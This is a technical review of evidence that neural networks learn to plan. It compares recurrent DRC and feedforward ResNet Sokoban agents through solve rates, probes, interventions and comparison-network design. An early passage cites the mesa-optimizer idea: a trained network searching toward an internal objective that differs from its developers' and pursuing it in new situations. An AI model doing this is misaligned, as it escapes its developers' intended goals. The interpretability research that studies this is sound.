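# Feedforward networks, early checkpoints and searchless chess models as non-planning comparisons

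## Planning, search and what a comparison network has to show

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing what to do now by working out what later actions would lead to. Older game-playing programs plan because their programmers wrote the procedure. A chess engine, for example, generates continuations, scores the positions they end in and plays the most promising move. A neural network starts with no such procedure. Training gradually adjusts the parameters in its layers of arithmetic until the outputs are good. Since 2019, however, several research groups have argued that some networks learn to plan, with examples from puzzle games, chess and language models.

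Part of the evidence that a network plans is comparative. Researchers find a measurable property in a supposed planner, for instance that a simple formula can predict its future moves from its internal state, and then look for the same property in a network they presume not to plan. The property is called a signature of planning, and the second network is called a comparison network. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the comparison network really does not plan and on how else the two networks differ.

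The question is relevant to AI safety. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the term mesa-optimizer in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* for a trained network that itself searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. That objective may differ from the one the developers trained for, and the network could then competently pursue the wrong goal in situations unlike its training. They also hold that a network's internal structure, not its behaviour, determines whether it is an optimizer, so a claim to have found a mesa-optimizer needs evidence of search inside the network.

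### Plan, look-ahead and search

A plan is a sequence of future actions that a network represents before it takes them. Look-ahead means using information about future moves or positions to choose the present move. Search also requires the network to generate several possible plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the best plan.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) describes a chess position in which White's only winning move puts a knight on g6. A pawn has to capture the knight, and a rook then gives checkmate on h4. A player who moves the knight because of the later rook move is looking ahead, even if they consider no other line. A player who also follows other lines and chooses this one because of its outcome is searching. A player might also find the knight move without looking ahead or searching, by using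 a heuristic, which is a rule about the current position that works often enough without considering what happens later.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network of the chess engine Leela considers more than one possible sequence of moves. This would count as search only if the network also scored the sequences and used the scores to choose among them.

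### Sokoban and its levels

Much of the detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a grid puzzle. In the usual research version, four boxes and four target squares lie among walls on an 8-by-8 board. The agent (the network that plays) moves up, down, left or right, and pushes a box by stepping into its square. It cannot pull a box or push one into a wall or another box. A level ends when every box is on a target, or after about 120 steps. The agent gains 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again, gains 10 for finishing and loses a small amount for every step. The game appeals to people who study planning because a box pushed into a corner cannot be pulled back out, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

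Most studies draw on the same collection of levels, which Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) released in unfiltered, medium and hard grades with *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. For the medium grade, they kept only levels that a small trained agent, with its memory wiped at every step, had failed to solve in ten attempts. This selection may tilt later comparisons against other networks without memory, and several of the published comparisons use medium levels.

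### Probes, interventions and thinking steps

A probe is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to read some fact from a network's activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an output. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) gave each probe the 32 activations for one square of the Sokoban board. The probe predicted in which direction, if any, the agent would next push a box off that square. With five possible answers (four directions and "never"), the probe has 160 parameters, so it has little capacity to compute the answer itself.

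To check this, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw board. They scored the probes by F1, an accuracy measure that combines precision and recall and suits cases where some answers are rare. For the answer "up", the probe scored 0.91 on the activations of the agent's second layer and 0.00 on the raw board. When the probe also received the eight neighbouring squares, it scored 0.93 on the activations and 0.40 on the raw board. A larger probe evidently computes some of the answer itself, so a high score on the activations is hard to interpret without the raw-board score.

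Even a fact that a probe reads reliably may play no part in the agent's choice. An intervention tests for this. Researchers edit the activations so that the probe's reading changes, and then see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. The method of Bush and colleagues is a simple addition,

g′ = g + w,

where g is the set of activations at a square and w is the list of weights that the probe learned for the desired answer. In 200 hand-made levels with a short and a long path to the boxes, such edits to the third layer made the agent solve the level by the long path 98.8% of the time. Random vectors of similar size managed 27.8%, though with very wide variation from one vector to the next.

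A probe can decode a network's future moves from a representation that has little effect on what the network does. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a probe for the agent's future directions that reached an F1 score of 72.3%, but editing the representation it read changed the agent's action as intended in only 7.1% of cases. For the future directions of boxes, the figures were 86.4% and 49.3%. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) similarly argues that showing planning in a language model requires more than decoding a word the model will write later; the representation of that word must also cause the model to write a context that leads up to it.

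Thinking steps test only behaviour. The agent sees the same observation several times, and the environment ignores its actions during these steps. If the agent has memory, its internal state keeps changing, so it gets extra computation without new information. The planning effect is the resulting rise in the share of levels solved. Guez and colleagues found a rise of about 5% on medium levels for their DRC agent, a recurrent network that carries its internal state from one step to the next.

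The effect can be much larger on levels designed to penalize hasty moves. Bush and colleagues made 200 levels in which one box and its target are at the mouth of a corridor and another box and target are at the far end. If the agent immediately pushes the near box onto its target, it earns a point but permanently blocks the corridor. Their DRC agent solved none of these levels without thinking steps and the vast majority with them.

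### Three published standards

Researchers disagree about what a network has to do to count as planning. Many definitions require explicit deliberation with a model of the environment. Guez and colleagues doubted that a definition should exclude a deep network that has learned to imitate a planning procedure almost perfectly. They instead used a behavioural standard, under which a planning agent should generalize to new situations, learn from relatively little data and make good use of extra thinking time. They tested generalization on levels outside the training set and on levels with more boxes, and data efficiency by cutting the training set to as few as 1,000 levels.

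All of these effects could have causes other than planning. Extra time, for example, should help any computation that works by repeating small steps. A network that marks the squares the agent can reach, extending the marked area by one square on each pass, would do better with more passes even though it contains no plan.

Bush and colleagues define planning by what happens inside the network. An agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. It need not have an explicit model of its environment, so long as it predicts consequences somehow. Their evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others. They use probes to test whether the agent forms plans and interventions to test whether plans influence its actions, and they report numbers and baselines for both. For evaluation they rely mainly on examples in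 which the decoded plan first sends a box along a short, blocked route and some steps later along a longer route that works. They call this suggestive, which seems right. A plan that improves over time may have been evaluated, but a process that fills in missing pieces in a fixed order could look much the same.

Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish search, as defined earlier, from having a causally represented plan. Both are often called "planning". An agent has a causally represented plan if two conditions hold. First, a simple model can use the network's current activations and a possible later state of the board to predict what the agent will do in that state. Second, when researchers alter the activations so that the simple model predicts a different action, the agent's action changes accordingly. An agent can have such a plan without ever comparing it to an alternative.

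The 2024 study found strong evidence that the DRC causally represents a plan, but concluded with low confidence that the network does not search. Probing did not reveal a separate value for each candidate plan, and the thinking time the network needed on a level did not track the effort that A*, a standard search algorithm, needed on the same level.

Later work on the same network makes that conclusion look less secure. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces how the weights build a plan. Path segments grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a path and erase its last few steps. Where segments conflict, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the others. The network therefore represents alternatives and selects among them. Whether this is search depends largely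 on whether the strength of an activation amounts to an evaluation of a predicted outcome, which is less clear.

The standards can also give conflicting results for a single agent. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a ResNet agent, a feedforward network with no memory between steps, and used a probe to predict its future box movements with an F1 score of 84.5%, close to the figure for the DRC. The agent therefore represents a plan by the predictive half of their test. It fails the behavioural standard because thinking steps cannot help it. Given the same observation, it computes the same activations again. Any network without memory would fail the thinking-step test, even one that ran a complete search within each step, because the test measures whether computation carries over between steps.

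### What a comparison assumes

Some of a probe's success at reading an agent's future moves has nothing to do with planning. If a box stands two squares from a target with nothing in between, most competent players will push it there, so their next moves are predictable from their competence alone. The probe's success should therefore be compared with how well the same probe would do on a network that does not plan. A signature, such as the probe's success, supports the claim of planning to the extent that P(signature | planner) exceeds P(signature | non-planner). Studying only the supposed planner leaves P(signature | non-planner) unknown. Researchers try to estimate it with comparison networks, often using one or a few trained networks.

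The estimate rests on two assumptions: that the comparison network does not plan, and that it otherwise resembles the supposed planner.

Researchers seldom test directly whether the comparison network plans. They tend to infer that it does not from its architecture, an early stage of training or weak play. The inference from architecture is less secure than it looks, because deep feedforward networks should in principle be able to run iterative procedures within a single step, as Guez and colleagues wrote. If the comparison network does plan to some degree, the gap between the two networks understates how much planning contributes. A reader may also wrongly dismiss a signature that both networks share as unrelated to planning, when both networks plan.

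As for resemblance, write S(A) for the strength of the signature in the supposed planner and S(B) for its strength in the comparison network. The gap between them then has several parts:

S(A) − S(B) = planning + parameters + serial depth + memory + training + skill

Each word on the right stands for the share of the gap that comes from a difference in that respect.

- A network with more parameters can store more heuristics, and may play well for that reason alone.
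- Serial depth is the number of layers that a network applies one after another before it acts. More of it allows longer chains of computation of every kind, planning included. Guez and colleagues concluded from their own experiments that capacity and iteration both drive performance.
- Memory lets a network reuse at one step what it computed at an earlier one. Thinking steps depend on it entirely.
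- Training differs in length and in data, sometimes by a lot. Bush and colleagues trained their main agent for 250 million steps and Taufeeque and colleagues trained theirs for about 2 billion, so figures from the two studies do not belong side by side without a correction.
- Skill affects the signature as well as the score. A weak agent that gets stuck and wanders about has a future that is harder to predict, and a probe may do worse on it for that reason, whatever the agent represents.

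The effect of planning is easiest to isolate when the comparison network does not plan and the networks match in the other five respects. Otherwise, researchers can measure some of the other effects separately, using additional networks that differ in one respect at a time. Sometimes the direction of a mismatch is enough to make it an unlikely explanation. The ResNet agent of Taufeeque and colleagues has 3.07 million parameters and their main DRC agent has 1.29 million, so a shortage of parameters is unlikely to be why the ResNet does worse. This does not rule out serial depth, memory or the other remaining differences.

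The equation treats some factors as separate when they may not be. A network that plans over many steps probably needs serial depth or memory to do it, so removing these to make a fair comparison network may also remove the planning. In that case, no experiment of this design can separate the effect of planning from that of depth or memory. Matching two networks on performance raises a similar difficulty. Planning is supposed to make an agent better at the game, so researchers who match on performance may remove part of the effect they want to measure, or may pick a comparison network that makes up for the lack of planning with unusually good heuristics.

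Interventions avoid this problem because the network has the same parameters, depth, memory and training before and after the edit. But they test only whether the agent uses the edited representation, not how common such representations are among networks that nobody suspects of planning.

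## Recurrent and feedforward agents compared by performance in Sokoban

The simplest way to compare agents is by how many levels they solve. If planning helps in Sokoban, an agent that plans should solve more levels than one that does not. In 2019, Guez and colleagues compared their recurrent DRC agent with several other networks, two of them feedforward, and the DRC solved the most levels. Later researchers have cited results like this as evidence of planning.

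### How a DRC agent chooses a move

DRC stands for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a standard recurrent layer that carries a set of numbers, its cell state, from one step to the next. Learned gates control how much of the cell state the layer keeps, overwrites and passes on. A ConvLSTM arranges the cell state as a grid. In the Sokoban agent, each layer holds 32 numbers for every square of the 10 by 10 board, which includes a border of walls. The layer updates each square from the activations at that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights for every square.

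At each environment step t, the agent computes its move as follows.

1. A small convolutional encoder turns the picture of the board into a grid of features, i_t.
2. A stack of D ConvLSTM layers, each with its own weights, processes the grid from bottom to top. Every layer receives i_t, its own last output and the output of the layer below. The bottom layer has nothing below it, so it receives the top layer's output from the previous pass.
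3. The agent repeats this pass N times on the same i_t with the same weights. Each pass is one internal tick.
4. A fully connected layer of 256 units reads the top layer's output together with i_t. From these it produces a probability for each move and an estimate of future reward.

If s is the combined state of all the layers and f is one pass through them, the update for a whole step is

s_t = f(f(… f(s_{t−1}, i_t) …, i_t), i_t), with f applied N times.

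Such an agent is usually called DRC(D,N). DRC(3,3), the most studied version, uses the update f(f(f(s_{t−1}, i_t), i_t), i_t). The innermost term, s_{t−1}, is the state left by the previous move, so each move continues from earlier computation.

Within a layer, the update is

c_new = F ⊙ c_old + I ⊙ C

h_new = O ⊙ tanh(c_new)

where c is the cell state, h is the layer's output, C is the proposed new content and ⊙ multiplies two grids entry by entry. The gates F, I and O hold numbers between 0 and 1. Where F is close to 1 and I is close to 0, a square keeps what it had. The layer can therefore store something about a square, such as the direction in which a box will later leave it, for many moves.

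DRC(3,3) applies nine ConvLSTM layers in sequence before each move. Because its state carries over between moves, the longest chain of computation behind the tenth move is 90 layers. The agent also has a shortcut called pool-and-inject, which summarizes each layer's output over the whole board and feeds the summary back to every square at the next tick. Without it, information would spread only one square per layer. Guez and colleagues removed this shortcut and other refinements one at a time and found none critical. Without pool-and-inject, the agent learned more slowly at first but reached the same final score.

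The agent's design includes no model of the game and no procedure for comparing moves, so if the agent plans, it learned to do so during training.

### Results against feedforward networks

The ResNet agent of Guez and colleagues applies 27 convolutions to the board before each move. It has nine sections, each with one convolution and two residual blocks. Each residual block applies one convolution and adds the result to the block's input. Guez and colleagues chose this network as the best of several ResNets they tried. Their CNN agent is simpler, with nine convolutions in a row and no residual connections. Both networks end in a fully connected layer of 256 units, as the DRC does, and compute each move from the current board alone.

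They also built a flat LSTM, a recurrent agent without the grid. It has three layers and three ticks, like DRC(3,3), but it first compresses the encoded board into 200 numbers. Three more agents have designs that mirror a planning procedure. I2A simulates possible futures with a learned model of the game. ATreeC is structured like a search tree. VIN is structured like value iteration, a method that works out how good each position is from the positions that can follow it.

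All of these agents learned by reinforcement learning from unfiltered levels. The table gives the share of unfiltered test levels that each one solved.

| Agent | Design | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | recurrent, grid-shaped state | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | feedforward, 27 convolutions | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | feedforward, 9 convolutions | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | simulated futures | 21% | 84% |
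| Flat LSTM | recurrent, no grid | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | search-tree structure | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | value-iteration structure | 12% | 56% |

The DRC's advantage over the feedforward agents is mostly that it learns faster. It leads the ResNet by 66 percentage points after 20 million steps and by 3 after a billion. The late gap is still meaningful because the ResNet leaves four times as many levels unsolved, but the ResNet is also a strong player, eventually solving 96% of new levels without any memory.

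In Guez and colleagues' experiments, ResNets did not match the best recurrent agents, and feedforward networks cannot store the partial results of a plan between moves. But recurrence is not sufficient on its own. The flat LSTM also carries its state forward and has about as many parameters as DRC(3,3), yet it finished 22 points behind the ResNet. Guez and colleagues therefore attributed part of the best recurrent agents' performance to their grid-shaped state.

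I2A, ATreeC and VIN have components designed for planning, but after a billion steps all three performed worse than both feedforward agents. This ranking makes it hard to infer planning from the score. In the terms used earlier, P(high score | non-planner) may be large, and P(high score | planner) is evidently not close to 1.

*Thinker* (2023), which introduced an agent that learns to plan with a learned model of the game, reports similar results. After 50 million frames, the new agent solved 95% of levels, the DRC 93% and the remaining baselines at most 45%. One of those baselines was MuZero, which runs a tree search over a learned model before it moves. *Thinker* attributes the DRC's lead to "its well-suited prior for the game", meaning that the architecture's built-in assumptions fit Sokoban. They fit because what happens to a box depends on the squares next to it, and a ConvLSTM updates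 each square from its neighbours. The ResNet and the CNN also use local convolutions, so locality cannot explain the whole advantage. Unlike the DRC, they do not repeat a local update with the same weights or carry a grid of activations from one move to the next. Both features would help an agent that plans, but they could also help one that does not.

### Parameters, computation and depth

A difference in size between the agents could also explain the difference in performance. Guez and colleagues listed 52.6 million parameters for the Sokoban ResNet, about 26 times the 2.0 million they listed for DRC(3,3). Taufeeque and colleagues rebuilt both agents and counted 3.07 million parameters for the ResNet and 1.29 million for DRC(3,3), as given earlier. They confirmed with the original team that the rebuilt networks were comparable in size to the originals, and reported that some of the published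 figures were typographical errors.

They did not say which figures were wrong, but the ResNet's is probably the wrong one. Adding up the parameters in the layers described in 2019 gives about 3.2 million for the ResNet and 2,089,222 for the CNN, which exactly matches the CNN's published number.

Size might explain the ResNet's slow start if it were 26 times larger than the DRC, but it is a much less natural explanation at the corrected ratio of 2.4. At either ratio the ResNet is the larger network, so a shortage of parameters does not explain the slow start. Results from other games are similar. In Boxworld, where the agent must collect coloured keys in the right order, the DRC solved about 80% of levels after 200 million steps with 3.6 million parameters, while the best ResNet solved about 50% with 3.8 million.

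Total parameter counts can mislead here because many of the agents' parameters are in the fully connected layer at the end. In the rebuilt networks, that layer has about 0.82 million parameters in the DRC and 1.64 million in the ResNet. The ResNet is also larger in the convolutional parts, which process the board and where size matters most, with about 1.43 million parameters to the DRC's 0.46 million.

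Based on a rough estimate from layer sizes, the DRC and the larger ResNet each perform around 140 million multiplications per move. The DRC runs its three ConvLSTM layers three times per move, so it applies nine ConvLSTM layers in sequence after a two-layer encoder, while the ResNet applies 27 convolutions. The ResNet is therefore at no disadvantage in parameters, computation per move or serial depth per move.

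*Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), a post about the replication, notes that the DRC beat a ResNet with more than twice its parameters and describes this as "further demonstrating the utility of planning". The parameter counts don't show that planning explains the DRC's advantage. They rule out a larger parameter count as the explanation, but leave at least three other alternatives to planning.

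Weight sharing could account for much of the difference in learning speed. Suppose extending a path by one square is a useful operation. The DRC can learn it once and apply it at every tick of every move, whereas the ResNet has to learn a version of it in each layer that needs it. The same would be true of operations that don't involve plans, such as marking which squares the agent can reach.

Memory could help because the board changes little from one move to the next. Much of what an agent has computed about walls, reachable squares and stuck boxes remains true after it moves, but the ResNet has to recompute it at every move.

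Memory also lets an agent build up serial depth over several moves, which is an advantage separate from memory itself. By its third move, the DRC has applied 27 ConvLSTM layers in sequence, as many as the ResNet has convolutions, and this number keeps growing while the ResNet's stays fixed. Many Sokoban levels allow a few harmless moves at the start, so an agent with memory can finish a long calculation before it has to push a box.

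The ResNet may also plan. A probe can decode the ResNet's future box moves about as well as the DRC's, and Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of planning in their own ResNet agent. If both agents plan, the gap between their scores does not measure how much planning improves performance.

### The medium and hard levels

On unfiltered levels, good agents all end up close to 100%, so researchers often turn to the medium and hard ones.

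The medium set contains only levels that a small agent without memory had failed ten times. That agent was a DRC(1,1), with one layer and one tick, and it solved about 95% of unfiltered levels. If it solves a given level with probability p on each attempt, the chance that the level passes the filter is

(1 − p)^10,

which is 35% when p is 0.1 and only 0.1% when p is 0.5. The medium set therefore consists almost entirely of levels that one particular memoryless agent rarely solved.

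A DRC(1,1) whose memory is reset at every step is in effect a feedforward network. Some of the levels it failed are hard for any agent, but it must have failed others because it was shallow or had no memory between steps. The ResNet is much deeper, so it may not be limited by depth, but it also lacks this memory, which a recurrent agent has. The medium levels therefore favour the DRC over the ResNet to some unknown degree, even if neither plans.

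The hard set has a second filter. Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on a mixture of unfiltered and medium levels until it solved around 85%, ran it on a separate batch of medium levels and kept the first 3,332 that it failed ten times. Both a memoryless agent and a recurrent one have therefore failed on the hard levels, and the second filter biases the set against DRC(3,3) in particular. Neither the medium set nor the hard set is neutral between the two architectures. A better test would grade levels by a measure that doesn't depend on either network, such as the length of the shortest solution. Taufeeque and colleagues have computed optimal solutions with A* search, which could be used to build such a test.

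### Matching the agents on performance

Taufeeque and colleagues trained both agents on unfiltered levels for 2 billion steps and recorded their performance during training. The table shows the share of levels solved.

| Training steps | DRC(3,3), unfiltered | ResNet, unfiltered | DRC(3,3), medium | ResNet, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.4% | 87.8% | 47.9% | 18.6% |
| 500 million | 97.9% | 93.1% | 66.6% | 39.7% |
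| 1 billion | 99.2% | 95.4% | 70.4% | 50.0% |
| 2 billion | 99.3% | 97.9% | 76.6% | 59.4% |

With equal training, the DRC outperforms the ResNet on medium levels throughout, by 29.3 points at first and 17.2 at the end. The gap was still narrowing when training stopped, so its final size depends partly on when the researchers chose to stop.

This comparison also mixes planning with general skill. The DRC is better on unfiltered levels too, and a better player will tend to do better on harder levels, whatever makes it better. Performance matching tries to remove this difference in skill by comparing the agents at points where they score equally on a chosen test. The unfiltered levels can serve as that test, and the table contains two exact matches.

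Both agents solve 97.9% of unfiltered levels when the DRC has trained for 500 million steps and the ResNet for 2 billion. At those checkpoints, the DRC solves 66.6% of medium levels and the ResNet 59.4%. Matching the agents on unfiltered levels therefore reduces the DRC's lead on medium levels from 17.2 points to 7.2.

The other match has the opposite result. The DRC after 100 million training steps and the ResNet after a billion both solve 95.4% of unfiltered levels, but the ResNet solves more medium levels, 50.0% to 47.9%. Most of the DRC's gain from thinking steps had appeared by 70 million training steps, so by that measure it should already have had the advantage at 100 million. This is evidence against the idea that the DRC's later lead came from learning to plan between 100 and 500 million steps.

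Chance could account for much of the disagreement. The unfiltered test has 1,000 levels, so the standard error is about 0.45 points for a score near 97.9% and about 0.66 points for a score near 95.4%. Between the two matching points, each extra point on unfiltered levels went with 7.5 more points on medium levels for the DRC and 3.8 for the ResNet. A one-point error in the match could therefore produce or erase most of the 7.2-point lead.

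This comparison also uses only one training run per architecture. Taufeeque and colleagues trained five of each agent and picked one of each for the main analysis, and they report large variation between runs and large swings during training. A proper matching experiment would use all the runs and many saved checkpoints, and fit a curve of score on medium levels against score on unfiltered levels for each architecture.

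They plotted scores for checkpoints of different architectures on unfiltered, medium and hard levels. They read the plots as showing that ResNets and DRCs that do about equally well on easier levels also do about equally well on harder ones, though DRC(1,1) does somewhat worse than the trend. This suggests that the true difference between the architectures at equal skill is small, and that selecting medium levels against a memoryless agent did not bias the results much.

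The ResNet had four times as much training as the DRC in the first match and ten times as much in the second, all on unfiltered levels. Long training may have taught it rules that suit those levels but work less well on medium ones, which would make it look worse at the 97.9% match for reasons unrelated to planning. This difference in training is hard to avoid, because faster learning is one of the DRC's main advantages.

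### The same network with and without memory

Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*. They trained Sokoban agents built from ConvLSTM layers in two versions, differing only in whether the agent carried its state from move to move. Both versions made a single pass through their layers per move, with no repeated ticks. The researchers set three budgets of computation per move and, within each, varied the split between adding layers and widening them. Because every layer runs once per move, agents matched on computation also have roughly equal numbers of parameters in those layers.

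After 50 million steps, the best agents with memory solved 92.7%, 96.7% and 98.7% of unfiltered test levels at the small, medium and large budgets, compared with 74.6%, 86.7% and 93.0% for the best agents without memory. At equal computation, memory raised the share of levels solved by about 18 points at the small budget and about 6 at the large one.

The results by number of layers reveal more about why. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

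| Layers | Small budget, memory | Small budget, no memory | Large budget, memory | Large budget, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0% | 3.2% | 96.2% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 91.9% | 30.5% | 98.5% | 52.9% |
| 4 | 92.7% | 59.6% | 98.7% | 78.5% |
| 8 | 86.1% | 74.6% | 95.7% | 92.0% |
| 16 | 79.0% | 73.2% | 88.6% | 93.0% |

A one-layer agent without memory solves very few levels, and widening it barely helps, but the same design with memory solves most of them. This would fit with memory mainly serving to extend a chain of computation over several moves. Memory helps less as the networks gain more layers per move, and with 16 layers and the large budget, the agent without memory does better. That reversal may not be reliable, since the recurrent agents' scores at that setting varied by several points between runs. Anokhin and colleagues also suggest that deep recurrent networks may be harder to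 train with their method.

At the large budget, the best memoryless agent solved 93% of levels after 50 million steps. *Thinker* gives the same share for the DRC at that point, while the feedforward ResNet in *Thinker* solved at most 45%. The experiments used different code and network sizes, so the numbers are only loosely comparable. Still, agents without memory clearly don't always learn slowly, and some of the early gap between the DRC and the ResNet in the 2019 figures probably came from other differences between the two designs or from how the researchers trained them.

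Even this experiment changes more than memory, because a ConvLSTM's gates for managing a cell state are partly wasted in an agent whose cell state is always zero. Anokhin and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a simpler convolutional layer that has no cell state. The only difference in the recurrent version was a connection that fed the last layer's output from the previous move into the first layer. The recurrent version again needed fewer layers than the memoryless version to reach its best performance.

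Memory can also raise the score without any planning. In the test, agents always played their most probable move, so an agent without memory always made the same move on the same board. If it returned to an earlier position, it would repeat the same moves until time ran out, whereas an agent with memory could break out of the loop. Such loops are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because agents with memory also earned higher rewards during training, when agents sample their moves from the probabilities they compute. The best average reward per level was 9.2 with memory and 5.9 without at the small budget, and 10.2 and 9.4 at the large budget.

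## Plan representations inside feedforward agents

The ResNet agent's scores do not show whether it plans, but researchers can look for a plan inside it. Two groups have done this, each applying the kind of probe it had used on the DRC to its own ResNet agent. Both could read the agent's future moves from its activations.

### Future box moves in the ResNet

Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes for the future directions of boxes on three agents. The table shows how well the probes did.

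| Agent | F1 score | Levels | Activations per square |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 86.4% | hard, without the first five steps | 192 |
| ResNet | 84.5% | medium | 1,024 |
| DRC(1,1) | 72.3% | medium | 64 |

By this measure, the ResNet's future behavior can be decoded about as well as DRC(3,3)'s, and better than that of DRC(1,1), which has a memory. But the three tests differ, and the 2-point gap between the ResNet and DRC(3,3) means little.

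The hard levels probably lowered DRC(3,3)'s score, because moves there are harder to predict. Excluding the first five steps of each episode, when the agent is still forming its plan, raised the score.

The ResNet's probe also received more information than the probe for DRC(3,3). It took in activations from every block, more than five times as many numbers per square, and could combine early and late stages of the computation. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained a separate probe on each layer of the ResNet, the best one scored only 63.9%. They think the layers compute different parts of the plan. The combined probe may also compute part of the plan itself, by adding up weak clues from many layers. A probe on the raw board would help separate these possibilities, but they report none for the ResNet.

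Such choices can matter a lot. DRC(1,1) scores 72.3% in the table, but about 60% where the researchers track the score over thinking steps. DRC(3,3) scores about 84% on that second measurement.

Another problem with the ResNet's data is that the agent solved only 59.9% of the levels on which the researchers recorded its activations. Unsolved levels run until time is up, so they may well have supplied more than half of the recorded steps. When an agent without memory gets stuck, it may stop pushing boxes or repeat the same few pushes, and a probe can predict either behavior without finding a plan.

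The DRC's decoded plan improves over the first few moves of a level, whereas the plan decoded from the ResNet, which has no memory, does not improve after the first move. The probe could predict about 80% of the ResNet's box moves 50 steps before they happened, compared with at least 90% for DRC(3,3).

The study's introduction describes the ResNet's plan representation as causal, but the appendix on the ResNet covers only prediction. It describes no experiment in which the researchers edited the ResNet's activations and checked whether its moves changed, although their own definition of a causally represented plan requires one. This matters because the DRC's representation of its own future directions predicted those directions, but the DRC did not use it.

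### The intervention results for the DRC

Bush and colleagues intervened on a ResNet using a procedure they had developed on DRC(3,3), so the DRC results are the natural comparison.

Besides future box pushes, Bush and colleagues probed for the direction from which the agent will next step onto each square. They measured success by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the five possible answers and so gives rare answers as much weight as common ones. Taufeeque and colleagues pooled the answers before computing F1, so scores from the two studies are not comparable. In the DRC, the probes did much better than raw-board probes in all three layers. Their scores varied little between layers, but when the agent had five thinking steps, they rose over the 15 extra ticks.

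The interventions used two sets of 200 levels, each made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. The first set, mentioned earlier, has a short and a long route to the boxes. In the second, three boxes stand next to targets and the fourth can reach its target by a short or a long route. Without an edit, the agent takes the short route. The edit adds the probe's vector for "never" to squares along the short route and the vector for the desired direction where the long route begins. It succeeds if the agent then solves the level by the long route. The table gives success rates, each averaged over five trained probes or five random vectors.

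| Layer edited | Agent's path, trained probes | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors are a rough baseline. For the agent's path, their success rates average near 30% with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points, which is possible only if at least one random vector per layer sent the agent the long way in more than half of the levels. The result for box routes in the third layer is the most convincing, because the trained probes succeeded about 20 times as often as the random vectors and neither rate varied much.

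AI research agents have since repeated part of this work. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it forms plans. The team had no access to the web or the 2025 findings. Du and Chung had divided those findings into 11 parts, and the team recovered 8.33 of them on average. It did better on probing than on interventions, and it did not find that the Sokoban agent plans both forward from boxes and backward from targets. The underlying language models may have seen the original paper in training, so this is at best a partial replication. The results suggest that decoding an agent's future moves is easier than showing how the agent uses them.

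### Probes and interventions in a 24-block ResNet

Bush and colleagues' ResNet has 24 residual blocks, each with two convolutions, and holds 32 numbers per square throughout. They trained it for 250 million steps in the same way as their DRC and call the results preliminary.

Bush and colleagues trained separate probes on the output of each block. The probes for box moves became more accurate up to about the 10th block and less accurate after that, while the probes for the agent's own moves kept improving until about the 16th. They suggest that the network first computes where the boxes should go and then uses this to compute its own path. That order would make sense in Sokoban, where the agent has to walk to whichever side of a box it needs to push from.

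They also drew the decoded box plan at each of the first ten blocks for the opening position of four levels. In two of the levels, the network had a successful plan by the tenth block. In one of these, the plan at first sent both left-hand boxes to the leftmost target, which was the only one the upper box could reach. In later blocks, the plan sent the lower box to a target further away. In one of the two levels without a successful plan by then, the network still dropped an impossible route for one box. These changes look like the revisions that Bush and colleagues found in the DRC, but the examples were selected, and there is no count of how often such corrections occur or how often a good plan gets worse.

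The interventions required multiplying the probe vectors by four. Edits to the first block were very successful in both sets of levels. In later blocks, edits to the agent's path worked better than edits to box routes, which fits the idea that the network determines the box routes first.

The success at the first block is odd, because probes read the plan more accurately from later blocks. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network forms an initial plan in the first block, where it is easiest to change, and refines it afterwards. But the first block's activations can't reflect much of the board. If the convolutions cover 3 by 3 squares, as they do in the DRC, a square's activations after the first block depend only on squares up to two away. A probe there can find at most a guess based on nearby walls, boxes and targets.

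Early edits may work best for the simpler reason that more layers come after them. In a feedforward network, an edit affects only later layers, so an edit to the first block leaves 23 blocks to compute its consequences, while an edit to the 20th leaves four. In the DRC, the top layer feeds back into the bottom one at the next tick, so an edit to any layer can reach all the others.

### What the two controls rule out

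The raw-board probes show that the answer can't be read directly off a square or its immediate neighbours, so a probe on the network's activations can't be computing the answer by itself. This does not show that the network has computed a plan, because a convolutional network brings information from the whole board to every square whatever it is computing.

The problem is worse for a network without memory. Sokoban has no chance events, so if the ResNet always plays its most probable move, the current board determines all its future moves. Any layer that preserves the board therefore contains those moves in some form. A linear probe measures how accessible they are, and many useful features could make them more accessible. For example, a network that marks the nearest free target for each box already provides much of the information the probe needs on an easy level. A better baseline would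 apply the same probes to an untrained ResNet, or to one trained on another task with the same boards. The ResNet experiments of Bush and colleagues include neither.

In their later work on path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues read the DRC's plan directly from individual channels of the network. This evidence does not depend on a trained probe, which might compute the plan itself. No one has done a comparable analysis of the ResNet.

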